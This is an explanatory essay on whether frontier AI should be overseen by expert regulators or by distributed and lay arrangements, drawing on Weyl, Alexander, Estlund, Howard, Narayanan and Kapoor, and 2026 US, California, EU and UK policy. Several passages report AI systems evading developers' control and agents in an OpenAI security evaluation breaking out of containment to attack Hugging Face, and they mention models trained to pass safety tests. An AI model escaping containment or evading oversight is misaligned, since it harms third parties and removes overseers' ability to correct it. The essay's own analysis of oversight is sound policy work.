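# Governing advanced AI with and without experts: the arguments and the evidence

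## What is expert-led oversight of AI, and what would replace it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small number of companies build these models, and people disagree about who else should have a say in what the companies may do with them. The study of this problem is called advanced AI governance. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* defines the field broadly to include the norms, laws and institutions that affect AI systems at every stage from research to use. One of the field's older disputes is about how much authority experts should have. Some people want a specialist body with authority over AI developers. Others want that authority spread among citizens, markets, private auditors, courts and networks of peers, and a few of them would give experts no privileged role.

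The quarrel is easiest to follow through a single decision. A company has finished training a new model. Is it safe to release?

US government officials answered that question twice in June 2026. The Trump administration applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models from the AI company Anthropic, which forced them off public access for a time. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, traces the episode to April, when Anthropic announced that Mythos was unusually good at hacking. Then on June 26 OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a limited number of organisations that the federal government had vetted. OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration, according to RANE's *From laissez faire to licensing* (2026), and said that this should not become the long-term default.

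In the full form of expert-led oversight, a company would hand its model to a specialist regulator, whose own scientists would test whether it could, for example, help someone build a biological weapon. The regulator would then allow or forbid the release, and a politician who disliked the decision could not easily overturn it. In a weaker form, the scientists write the test report and the politician makes the final decision. The scientists still effectively decide if the politician lacks the staff to check their report.

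Under distributed governance, no one has final authority over a model's release. The company might hire one of several certified auditors. An insurer reads the audit and sets a premium or refuses cover. Outside researchers test the model and publish what they find, and if somebody gets hurt, a court decides whether the company was negligent. Any of them can make a release more expensive or more embarrassing for the company.

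The strong version is expert-free governance, in which the decision might go to a citizens' assembly of ordinary people chosen by lot, to a public vote, or to a betting market open to anyone. A virologist could address the assembly or place a bet, but her doctorate would not give her an extra vote.

### Engineers and architects

Critics of expert-led oversight often call it technocracy, a word that almost nobody applies to their own politics. According to the political theorist Alfred Moore, the American inventor William H. Smyth coined it in 1919 to mean rule by scientists and engineers. Smyth's contemporaries thought engineers could manage resources better than businessmen or politicians, and some wanted to replace the price system with surveys of energy use. The movement was briefly popular after the Depression began and then vanished, but people kept using the word. Moore writes in *Architects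 and Engineers* (2021) that most of its many later uses share the idea of power that people exercise or justify through special knowledge.

Much of the recent argument starts from a sharper definition by the economist Glen Weyl. *Why I Am Not A Technocrat* (Weyl, 2019) defines technocracy as the view that most of governance should fall to experts whose qualification is formal training in methods for optimising social outcomes. Under this arrangement, the public judges the results at the end, but before then it can contribute only through channels the experts have designed, such as votes, bets or "likes". Weyl counts AI alignment research, the effort to make AI systems pursue good goals, among his examples of technocratic thinking. He objects to technocracy for reasons covered in the next section, but he still gives experts a "critical role", provided they explain their designs plainly enough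 for outsiders to criticise and rework them.

Moore splits technocrats into two types, engineers and architects. Engineers see politics as a list of problems to solve. They intervene continuously, and to do that well they have to predict how people will behave. Architects have given up on such predictions. They design laws and institutions within which many people can try things, and they expect good solutions to emerge from the competition.

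Moore drew the distinction in a review of *Power Without Knowledge*, a book by the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman. Friedman argues that neither experts nor voters know enough about other people's beliefs to steer a society, and he proposes "exitocracy" wherever it can work. In an exitocracy, the state's main job is to maintain a framework in which people can leave one provider, employer or service for a better one. People who do this have to judge only their own situation, which they know fairly well.

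Moore thinks this approach largely replaces one kind of technocrat with another, because experts still have to design and maintain the framework. Those experts can be arrogant about how well they understand the limits of knowledge. He points to the Western economists who helped rebuild the institutions of post-Soviet Eastern Europe along market lines. Weyl uses the same episode as an example of technocratic failure, so his single definition covers both of Moore's types. The distinction is useful for AI because so many of the proposed replacements for a regulator are frameworks that someone must design. A market in AI auditors, for example, needs rules about who may audit, what standard they apply, and who pays, and whoever writes those rules has a good deal of power over what the auditors will find.

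Moore also uses floods to raise a problem about the boundary between private and collective matters. A homeowner can build a watertight wall, and firms can compete to sell better ones, but the water a wall keeps out runs onto the neighbour's land. Competition among wall-builders cannot settle where the boundary lies, and people dispute it in Miami, where some buildings have private sea walls. Dangerous AI models raise the same problem. A customer may be happy with a model while a stranger uses it to attack a hospital that had no say in the choice of provider.

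Friedman uses "technocrat" broadly, for anyone who thinks of politics as problem-solving, including ordinary voters and Donald Trump, whom he calls the "technocrat-in-chief". Moore objects that if technocracy is everywhere, a critique of it is just a critique of modern democratic politics. He has a point, and a narrower sense is more useful here. In that sense, technocracy is rule or regulation by people chosen for their technical expertise, while the public at most judges the results.

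Epistocracy, meaning rule by the knowledgeable or the wise, is closely related to technocracy. The philosopher David Estlund brought the term into current political theory in 2003. Its best-known defender, Jason Brennan, would tie people's share of political power to their competence, for example through a council whose members have to pass an exam. Epistocrats want to change who holds political power, whereas a technocratic regulator can exist in a country where every adult has one equal vote, and a legislature that set it up can abolish it. Calls for an AI regulator are generally for the technocratic kind, which would not necessarily end political equality, though a regulator that nobody outside can understand might weaken it in practice.

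### Two questions that get mixed up

In distributed governance, many separate actors share the work of making and checking decisions, and none has final authority over the whole. Political scientists call this polycentric governance when the actors form several centres with overlapping powers under some shared rules. Neither definition mentions laypeople, so power that leaves a central expert body need not go to non-experts.

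The blogger Scott Alexander made a version of this point against Weyl in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Weyl On Technocracy*. He thinks Weyl's "technocracy" is incoherent because it squeezes several different scales into one word, and he suggests five:

1. Did a planner lay the system out beforehand, or did it grow from the bottom up?
2. Does a fixed mechanism produce the decision, such as an exam score or a market price, or does somebody use judgment?
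3. Is the government closer to autarchy or to democracy?
4. Does expert opinion prevail, or popular opinion?
5. Do the planners consult the people whom the plan will hit?

A given arrangement can sit almost anywhere on each scale. A national citizens' assembly with a binding verdict on each new model would be lay and democratic, but as centralized as a licensing agency. A dozen competing audit firms full of former AI researchers would be dispersed, and could easily be more expert than the agency. California is setting up a system of private AI auditors by statute, so that system is both dispersed and planned from the top.

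The second scale, which runs from mechanism to judgment, is independent of these distinctions. A rule that holds back any model above a certain test score is a mechanism, whereas an evaluator's overall verdict is judgment. Alexander likes mechanisms because anyone can inspect them for bias, unlike an official's intuition. That advantage disappears if the mechanism is secret. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Trump's executive order of June 2026 requires several US agencies to build a "classified benchmarking process" for the cyber abilities of AI models and decide which ones count as a "covered frontier model". Outsiders can't inspect a classified benchmark, so they have to trust it much as they would trust an official's intuition.

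Alexander doubts his own fifth scale. He asks what an agency would do to seek democratic feedback, and whether it would put a suggestion box outside the office. His doubt is reasonable for cigarettes, the example he uses, and more so for AI, because it is often impossible to know before a model's release whom it may harm.

Whether AI oversight should be central or dispersed is a separate question from whether experts or lay people should do it, and each needs its own evidence. A single authority can be wrong for a whole country at once, which is a reason to have several authorities but not a reason to staff them with lay people. And if specialists share blind spots because they share a training, twelve audit firms that recruit from the same few graduate programmes will probably share them too.

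### Four degrees of expert involvement

Proposals for overseeing AI differ in how much they ask of experts, and four degrees are enough to sort most of them.

1. *Experts decide.* A specialist body allows or forbids, or its advice carries so much weight that the effect is the same.
2. *Experts advise.* Specialists test and report, and elected politicians or their appointees make the decision.
3. *Expertise is spread.* Auditors, insurers, researchers, standards groups and courts with expert witnesses each hold some of the knowledge and some of the power.
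4. *Expertise confers no special role.* Experts take part on the same terms as everyone else.

Most proposals called "decentralised" still rely on expertise but spread it more widely. For example, *White House AI vetting proposal is bad policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government vetting of models and favours industry standards that practitioners develop through experience. The think tank concedes that this is slower and messier than licensing, but expects it to adapt better and give established firms less protection from newcomers. These practitioners build and deploy AI, so they are experts by any ordinary test, and they work for the companies that the standards would bind. Weyl's own ideal also keeps the technical designer, but makes her answer to a wider public. Friedman's exitocracy comes closer to doing without experts because customers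 choose, but Moore's question about who builds the framework still applies.

Expert-free governance in the strict sense is rare, then, and a good record for auditors or insurers would be weak evidence for it.

The degrees overlap in practice. Advice becomes a decision when nobody can question it. Even a citizens' assembly hears witnesses, and whoever picks the witnesses has some influence over the result.

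### What there is to oversee

The suitability of an arrangement depends partly on the danger one has in mind. Three come up most.

Misuse is the deliberate use of a capable model to cause harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. US policy currently centres on cyber misuse. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a continuing shift in federal attention from whether AI systems have values compatible with human ones to security against attack.

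Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its developers did not intend and people can no longer reliably correct it or shut it down. It can happen without a malicious user, and it could begin inside a company before release, in which case a check at release would come too late. Reports of AI systems evading their developers' control led Trump in September 2026 to ask the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing", according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

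Accidents by AI agents are more mundane. An agent is a model that acts on its own, by browsing websites, running code or sending messages. An accident happens when an agent's mistake or bad shortcut does damage during an ordinary task, though its operators could have stopped it if they had noticed. Each accident may be small, but companies are deploying a great many agents.

Evidence of accidents, loss of control and misuse tends to turn up in different places. Customers and bystanders are likely to notice accidents. Early signs of lost control would mostly be in a developer's internal records. Intelligence agencies hold some of the information about misuse and will not publish it. An oversight arrangement that works well for one of these dangers could miss nearly all the evidence of another.

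### Who oversees frontier AI in December 2026

The United States is the hardest case to classify. Its system is formally voluntary. The June order asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a new model before other trusted partners receive it, and creates no licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress calls this "voluntary" in name only, given what happened to Fable and Mythos. The administration finished the detailed framework in August but had not released it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that it was still unclear which models the framework covers. Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions in June. Experts at CAISSI, the government's testing centre in the Commerce Department,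 advise the politicians who make the decisions. ABC News reported in November that CAISSI has no permanent leader, has stopped publishing its reports, and has been taking informal direction from a White House office.

California has gone the other way. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that together set up a framework for private verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The system is still mostly a plan, and the state has until January 1, 2029 to open the register (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

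The European Union comes closest to letting experts decide, through the AI Office, a specialist arm of the European Commission, but developers there don't need approval before releasing a model. Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the budget of its US counterpart, CAISI, but has no power to block a model.

| Where | Who oversees frontier AI | Main powers | Degree of expert involvement |
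|---|---|---|---|
| United States | White House and security agencies, with CAISSI as tester | Voluntary access before release; export controls in particular cases | Experts advise |
| California | Private verification organisations and registered auditors, under state criteria | Audits of compliance with state law; register due by 2029 | Expertise is spread (once the system runs) |
| European Union | European Commission, through its AI Office | Can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers | Experts decide, in effect, but mostly after release |
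| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Tests models and reports its findings | Experts advise |

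## Why take AI oversight away from experts?

People who want experts to have less authority over AI usually give at least one of four reasons. Some think experts lack knowledge that other people have. Some deny that expertise gives anyone the right to decide how much danger everyone else should face. Some fear a regulator's power more than the models it would regulate. Others expect dangerous capabilities to spread despite regulation and would rather prepare for the damage. Very few of these critics want experts to have no role at all, so this section examines how much each argument would reduce experts' authority.

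### What a regulator cannot find out

The knowledge argument is the oldest. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that a central planner could never collect most of the facts an economy depends on, such as which ship is about to sail half empty. These facts change daily, and the people who know them often couldn't put them in a report. Prices make it unnecessary to collect them. If a tin mine closes, tin becomes more expensive, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why.

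The political scientist James C. Scott made a similar case for practical skill in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In one of his examples, German foresters from the late eighteenth century onward replaced mixed woodland with straight rows of a single species, which they could count and cut easily. The first crop grew well, but later ones did badly because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and dead wood that kept the soil fertile. Scott thinks schemes like this do most harm when an authoritarian state imposes them on people too weak to resist, and those conditions would not apply to an AI regulator in a democracy.

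Weyl argues that experts' formal models have to leave things out to be useful, and that the people who build them tend to leave out the same things because they tend to share a training and a social class. He gives the example of mid-twentieth-century economists who managed demand by relying on the past relationship between inflation and unemployment. Businesses learned to anticipate the policy, the relationship broke down, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high. AI safety tests have a similar weakness, because a developer that knows the test can train its model to pass.

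Put together, the argument runs like this:

1. Good oversight of AI depends on knowledge scattered among the people who use AI or live with its effects.
2. Much of that knowledge never reaches a central body, or arrives too late, or doesn't fit the body's forms and tests.
3. A central expert body will therefore make mistakes that other people could have prevented.
4. So other people should make the decisions.

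To support the second premise, Weyl notes that experts talk to each other in papers, seminars and conversations but ask the public to respond through votes, bets and likes. If these signals carried enough information, experts could use them among themselves. He adds that a public that judges only final results can't object until after a disaster, which is a serious defect if the disaster could be a pandemic.

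The first premise is true of some AI dangers and false of others. If an AI agent starts cancelling patients' appointments, the clinic's receptionist will know before any regulator does. But neither she nor most of the model's users know whether it could help someone design a pathogen. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts might have the best command of scientific knowledge, though he added that somebody still has to choose them. Prices don't help much with pathogens, because they leave out the harm to strangers.

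Powerful AI might be able to collect the scattered knowledge for the regulator, but Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are sceptical of such hopes. In *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), they deny that artificial general intelligence promises a truly "post-human bureaucracy". An AI system could read every complaint the public files, but much of the knowledge Hayek had in mind is never put in one.

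The last step of the argument is the weakest. An expert body that misses some things may still miss fewer than anyone else would, and it could miss even fewer if it had to listen to receptionists.

### Weyl and Alexander

Scott Alexander's reply to Weyl on Astral Codex Ten begins by complaining that critics of technocracy always pick the same failures: Soviet collective farms, Brasília, and Robert Moses's rebuilding of New York. He offers five other cases that one could describe in the same hostile language, including compulsory vaccination, court-ordered school desegregation, and the US interstate highways. In these three, unelected specialists overrode furious popular opposition, and he thinks many such schemes went well.

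He also points out that the failures usually blamed on technocracy don't fit Weyl's definition of it, which requires formal training and selection on merit. Moses had no training in planning. Soviet leaders were not selected on merit, and Brasília's architect, Oscar Niemeyer, did not test his design by building a trial village and comparing it with a control.

Alexander's list refutes the claim that expert schemes always fail, but it can't show how often they fail, because he picked his cases by hand, as his opponents picked theirs.

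Alexander's other reply is that mechanical rules can protect a decision from the biases of the people who make it, like the ropes that tied Odysseus to the mast. In the 1920s, American college deans wanted fewer Jewish students than entrance tests were admitting, so they switched to judging the whole applicant. A biased test designer could have shifted the weights a little, but could not have rejected particular people on sight. Alexander also cites research in which a formula for diagnosing psychosis beat doctors, and usually beat even those who could consult it. He says he doesn't know whether this carries over to larger social decisions.

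This probably applies to AI only in part. A fixed rule about which models a company may release would make it harder for an official to favour a friend's company. But researchers could check the psychosis formula against many patients with known diagnoses. They have no comparable record of catastrophes from frontier models to check a release rule against, so an impartial rule could still allow dangerous models or block safe ones.

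Weyl replies in *Weyl Contra Me On Technocracy*. He concedes that he knew too little about the rationalist community he had criticised, a loose movement around formal reasoning to which Alexander belongs. He also says that he designs mechanisms for a living and meant the essay partly as self-criticism. He doesn't concede the point about cherry-picking. His essay had included recent failures, such as radio spectrum auctions so complicated that outsiders could not criticise them but well-connected consultants could profit from them. He says that crediting technocrats with desegregation ignores decades of activism. He also points to Taiwan, which he thinks handled Covid best, and where Audrey Tang, a minister who had rejected Silicon Valley rationalism, helped lead the response.

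Weyl is right that the judges who ordered desegregation were responding to a long popular campaign. But they also overruled local majorities, so the case doesn't clearly support either side. Taiwan is a good example of experts explaining themselves to the public, but it didn't do without them. Its vice-president when the pandemic began, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist.

The two men disagree less about mechanisms than their tone suggests. Weyl accepts mechanisms if the public has first argued about them in terms that people with different values can follow. His essay calls a design "legible" if outsiders can criticise it, and he would give up some performance to get that. Alexander notes that this reverses the usage of Scott, who worried about officials making the population legible to themselves. Weyl's standard would require an AI regulator to publish its tests in plain language and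 to accept warnings that don't fit its forms, and an expert body could do both.

### Who decides how much danger is acceptable?

Even if scientists correctly agree that a new model would speed up medical research and slightly raise the chance of a biological attack, someone must still decide whether the company should release it.

In simple cost-benefit terms, release is worthwhile only if *B* is greater than *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that release leads to a catastrophe, *L* is the loss if it does, and *B* is the benefit of release. Scientists can try to estimate *p*, but training in virology doesn't help them fill in *B* and *L*. Doing so requires deciding how many deaths it is worth risking for faster cures, and whether it matters that the people at risk may not be the people who get the cures.

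In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) make this case about the study of existential risk, which covers human extinction and other permanent losses of humanity's future. They worked at research centres in the field and thought its members had mixed their values into its science. They give the example of the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the largest existential risk of the coming century. He favours research into well-behaved advanced AI over delaying or stopping its development. Someone who valued a high-tech future less could accept his estimate of the danger and want a moratorium. Cremer and Kemp conclude that the choice of which risks to take must be democratic, and they would put proposals for reducing risk before assemblies of ordinary citizens.

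The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some political answers are better than others and that some people know more about which ones are better, but he denies that this knowledge gives them authority. "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" he asks in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He thinks that power over people needs a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and that any test for picking out the wise would fail this standard. Someone could reasonably suspect, for example, that the people who pass share a bias that cancels out their extra knowledge.

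The values argument then looks like this:

1. Whether to allow a dangerous technology depends partly on values.
2. Technical expertise does not make anyone's values more correct, and even a person with better values would not thereby gain a right to rule.
3. So expertise alone entitles nobody to make the final decision.

This argument is strong, but its conclusion is fairly modest. An assembly could decide to tolerate a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but it would still need someone to judge whether a model exceeds that limit. Cremer and Kemp likewise want researchers to separate the science of risk from its ethics as far as possible, because the two call for different skills and procedures. Estlund thinks democratic authority depends partly on democracy making better decisions than a coin toss would, and expert advice can help with that.

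The argument is also weaker against a regulator than against a council of the wise, because a regulator gets its authority from the legislature that created it. Vague laws are still a problem, because an agency required to keep AI "safe", without being told how safe, has to make the value judgment as well as the technical one.

Separating facts from values is also hard. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. Insurers can estimate the risk of car accidents from millions of past cases, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but AI catastrophe offers neither past cases nor a precise model. Forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert estimates one in ten and another one in ten thousand, the choice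 of expert may determine the decision. An assembly would therefore need to hear the disagreement, which a single official figure would hide.

Letting the public make the value judgment would not necessarily loosen the rules. Cremer and Kemp note a common complaint that citizens are far too cautious about nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. If citizens are as cautious about frontier AI, democratic control could be stricter than expert control, which would disappoint people who oppose regulators because they want fewer restrictions.

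### The danger of the gatekeeper

In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard favours fewer restrictions, at least on developers. His essay began as a critical review of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models. An authority would enforce the standards, either by penalising violations or by licensing the deployment and perhaps also the development of models. Howard pointed out that many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google.

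His argument has five steps:

1. A general-purpose model is like a computer, in that nobody can build one that is impossible to misuse.
2. A regulator that insists on safety will therefore have to keep full models away from the public and allow only restricted services, such as a chatbot.
3. Full access stays with a few companies, plus whoever can afford to train a model or manages to steal one.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, these few will have enormous power over everyone else, and they can use their models to build better ones.
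5. That would be worse than the misuse, so governments should regulate what people do with models and leave development alone.

Howard would still protect sensitive infrastructure such as chemical laboratories, and he would require companies to disclose when they connect AI to it. For safety more generally, he relies on open-source models, which let many people look for threats and work on defences. He also expects industry to capture a licensing board, and he worries about enforcement. Volunteers can pool their gaming computers over the internet to train a model, so a government would have to monitor personal computers to stop all unlicensed training.

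Cremer and Kemp share some of this fear. They describe a "stomp reflex", in which governments use a threat to justify emergency powers that they then abuse or keep. They cite a study that found more deaths in natural disasters when governments invoked more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's size and severity. This suggests that emergency powers may make disasters deadlier, though a government may also invoke more powers because its response is already going badly.

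The second step of Howard's argument is too strong. He reads the white paper's promise to "ensure" that AI serves the public interest as a promise of perfect safety, which would require restricting access to every model. But a regulator could aim for less than perfect safety. For instance, it could require developers to guard their models against theft and report accidents, while forbidding very little.

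Events since 2023 have supported Howard's fear of unequal access more than his explanation of it. The restricted release of GPT-5.6 in June 2026 created the haves and have-nots he predicted. But politicians and officials had pressed for the restriction, and an expert licensing board with published criteria might have been easier to challenge than they were.

Power has also been concentrating for reasons that have little to do with licences. *How AI Fails Us*, by Siddarth, Acemoglu, Weyl and colleagues (2021), argued that the dominant approach to AI tends to concentrate decisions in an engineering elite. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), by a writer who works on AI safety, blames cost, because better models need ever larger data centres that only a few organisations can afford. It concludes that no single government, laboratory or AI system should be in charge. On this view, refusing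 to create a regulator would leave a handful of companies with the power Howard worries about. Larger data centres also weaken his point about surveillance, at least for the newest models, because a government can watch a few enormous buildings without inspecting anyone's gaming computer.

Howard claimed that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a security evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Tiwari (2026), in *Can AI Be Governed?*, describes swarms of agents breaking out of their containment to coordinate the attack. Howard could reply that an agent with tools is already in use, even in a test. That would make his claim true by definition, but a rule that applies only when a product reaches customers would have applied too late to protect Hugging Face. The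 Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* warns that similar incidents could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law in light of its purpose.

He also wrote that "we have time", and cited an estimate that the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 was below 1%. That position looks much harder to defend now. Kapoor and Narayanan, whom he quotes as allies against licensing, expect rapid progress to continue and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. *Radical Optionality* adds the practical objection that governments can't wait until such a technology exists, because they need years to build the capacity to oversee it.

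Howard still wants expertise to inform policy. He wants policymakers to have more technical knowledge of their own so that they don't have to defer to industry. He also asks them to consult experts from every relevant field, as well as the people AI affects.

### Preparing for harm instead of preventing access

Narayanan and Kapoor object to nonproliferation, by which they mean any policy that tries to keep powerful AI in few hands. Licences to build models are one example and export controls on chips are another. They would put resilience first. A resilient society takes steps before harm occurs so that it can limit the damage and recover. Their case comes down to this:

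1. Nobody can reliably identify AI's risks in advance, and experts with different worldviews will go on disagreeing about them.
2. Nonproliferation will eventually fail, because knowledge of how to build models is widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling.
3. While it lasts, it makes society more fragile, because many services come to depend on a few models and a single flaw can affect them all.
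4. Many defensive measures help whether or not the worst fears about AI are correct.
5. So governments should put resilience ahead of nonproliferation.

Narayanan and Kapoor's standard illustration is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketing department or a thief, and the model lacks the information to distinguish them. The useful defences are outside the model, in spam filters, web browsers and staff training. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to strengthen many of these defences. Google, for example, has added language models to its tools for finding flaws in open-source software. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend controls on the purchase of dangerous materials, which would also stop a terrorist who had never used AI.

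The 2026 essay that Harvard's Berkman Klein Center announced as *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* sets out the costs of such intervention. Stephen Downes, a writer on educational technology who disagrees with the essay, quotes its three marks of an extraordinary intervention: it restricts activity because of harm that people anticipate but nobody has demonstrated, limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos arguably fit all three. A licensing agency that a legislature set up after open debate would not fit the last.

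Resilience is no use against harms that leave nobody to recover. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developers' or users' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. Research could also find that the risk is large, and by then it would be impossible to recall the open models they favour for the sake of competition. They admit this, and most of their proposals, such as early-warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would help whether the risk turns out to be zero or large. They recommend the riskier proposals only cautiously, and want governments to be ready to change course.

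They take some comfort from how slowly organisations adopt new technology. They argue that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and in 2025 they knew of no rapid adoption of AI in consequential work. But Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) report in *Load-Bearing* that AI is rapidly becoming integral to critical infrastructure in the United States, and that adoption is happening faster than the ability to guard against the risks is growing. This makes resilience more urgent, but it also means that a policy that depends on good defences may have to work without them for a while.

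*AI is Not Normal Technology* disputes the premise that AI resembles earlier inventions, arguing that its effects may arrive gradually at first without being ordinary. The essay accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may still be right, because slowing down defenders while attackers speed up would be a mistake. Kapoor and Narayanan's own language has moved in this direction. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani, they call advanced AI transformative (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). The three place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to sweep existing institutions aside and people who want technology to fit institutions as they are.

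This programme gives experts many roles. Narayanan and Kapoor want more technical expertise in government and more research on how criminals really use AI. They would replace a single AI regulator with several that might compete, similar to the polycentric governance that the political economist Elinor Ostrom studied. They also say that reducing uncertainty about AI is too important to leave to experts, and that elected policymakers should help decide what evidence to collect. Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. For example, they ask how drug regulators could make trials faster, and don't suggest abolishing them. Their evidence about AI's limits also depends on experts. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended research, expert reviewers judged the agents' papers and rejected them.

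A review in the legal journal Jotwell points out that their case against restricting models doesn't extend to laws about harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes and lost jobs.

### Removing experts or checking them

The values argument takes the most authority away from experts. If Estlund is right, scientific expertise alone does not entitle a panel to set the acceptable level of risk, and a legislature or a citizens' assembly should set it. Scientists would still estimate the risk, and outsiders would need enough access to their reasoning to notice when an estimate contained a value judgment.

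Howard argues against having a gatekeeper, and his reasoning doesn't depend on the gatekeeper's qualifications. Anyone who agrees with him should object just as much to a citizens' assembly with the sole power to license models, but could accept experts who have no power to block a model.

The knowledge argument supports taking oversight away from experts only where ordinary people know more about the danger than they do. That may be true of everyday accidents with AI agents. It is very unlikely to be true of pathogens or of what happens inside a developer's systems. In those cases, the argument supports checks such as published tests and an open channel for warnings. Resilience requires more experts than a single licensing agency would employ, spread across hospitals, software companies and several regulators.

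These arguments support governing AI without experts only if people without special training can also estimate technical risks about as well as specialists. Of these critics, only Cremer and Kemp really try to show that they can. They cite theoretical work and computer simulations in which a diverse group solves problems more accurately than a uniform group whose members are individually better.

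## Why put a central expert authority in charge?

One company's mistake about its own model can hurt people who never chose to use it. If the company has let others download the model, nobody can take it back. Supporters of a central authority want a specialist body that could stop such a release, because they doubt that developers will stop themselves often enough.

### The 2023 case for licences

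*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the white paper that Jeremy Howard attacked, makes this case in detail. It argues that frontier models give a regulator three problems that most software does not. First, developers don't know everything their models can do. They can't test every task, and users often find abilities the developers missed, as when people discovered that language models solve harder problems if asked to reason step by step. Second, safeguards fail because determined users keep finding ways around them. Third, models spread. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply to download its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted copies on several websites.

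These problems limit what industry-specific rules can do. A rule for power stations binds their operators, but a criminal with a leaked model will ignore it. Anderljung and colleagues therefore wanted oversight to begin with the developer. Safety experts, AI researchers, academics and consumer representatives would write the standards together. Developers would report to a regulator and accept outside testing.

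The test results would determine what happened to a model. One that posed no severe risk would face no extra restrictions. If the results were unclear, the developer would watch the model closely for perhaps a year. The developer could release a model with some dangerous uses if it added safeguards, such as identity checks on customers. If nobody could make the severe risks small enough, the developer would keep the model locked up and consider deleting it.

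For the riskiest models, the white paper considered licensing development as well as release, because thieves can steal a model before release and a company may use it heavily in-house. The United States has precedents for this. Anyone who wants to test an experimental aircraft needs a special certificate, and laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens have to register with the government and admit inspectors. The attack on Hugging Face, which began inside one of OpenAI's tests, strengthens the argument for overseeing development.

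Anderljung and colleagues were more cautious than their critics sometimes suggest. They thought licensing might be excessive for the models of 2023, and they warned that hasty rules could become fixed too early or entrench the largest companies. They also expected that a regulator with too little expertise would depend on industry for information and end up serving it. Their case against self-regulation is stronger than their case that a regulator would judge well, because they admitted that the tests a regulator would rely on were still at an early stage.

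### How mistakes add up

A mathematical argument supports the same conclusion, and it works even if every developer is honest and public-spirited. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often. For example, many people could have brought wild rabbits to Australia. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did so, expecting that a few would do little harm. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland, regardless of how many of his neighbours had decided against bringing rabbits in.

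The unilateralist's curse is the rising chance, as more actors can each act alone, that one who misjudges the risk will act. Suppose that *n* developers can each build a model with the same dangerous ability, and that each has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding that the model is safe to release. One developer avoids the mistake with probability 1 − *p*. If their mistakes are independent, all of them avoid it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that at least one releases the model is therefore

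1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* is 1%, this comes to about 5% for five developers and 63% for a hundred. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, each actor has about a 16% chance of misjudging a harmful project. With four such actors, the project is about as likely as not to go ahead.

A regulator that checks every release and catches 90% of the mistakes would cut each developer's chance of a wrongful release from 1% to 0.1%. The chance of at least one wrongful release among a hundred developers would fall from 63% to about 10%.

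A regulator that replaces the developers' judgement with its own may do much less good. If it errs 5% of the time, the public is no safer than with five developers who each err 1% of the time. Even this assumes the regulator rules once on the dangerous ability and its ruling binds every developer. If it judged each of the five developers' models separately, and its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one wrongful approval would be about 23%.

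So a regulator helps most as an extra check, especially when there are many developers. Only a few companies build frontier models now, so five is a more realistic number than a hundred. But the falling costs that Narayanan and Kapoor point to will increase the number of developers who could make the mistake.

These figures assume that errors are independent, which is unlikely to be exactly true because developers read the same research and use similar tests. If all hundred relied on one flawed test and always erred together, the chance of a wrongful release would be 1%, the same as for a single developer. A regulator that used that test too would miss the same mistakes, and its catch rate could be far below 90%. It needs its own tests, and preferably some staff who trained outside the companies.

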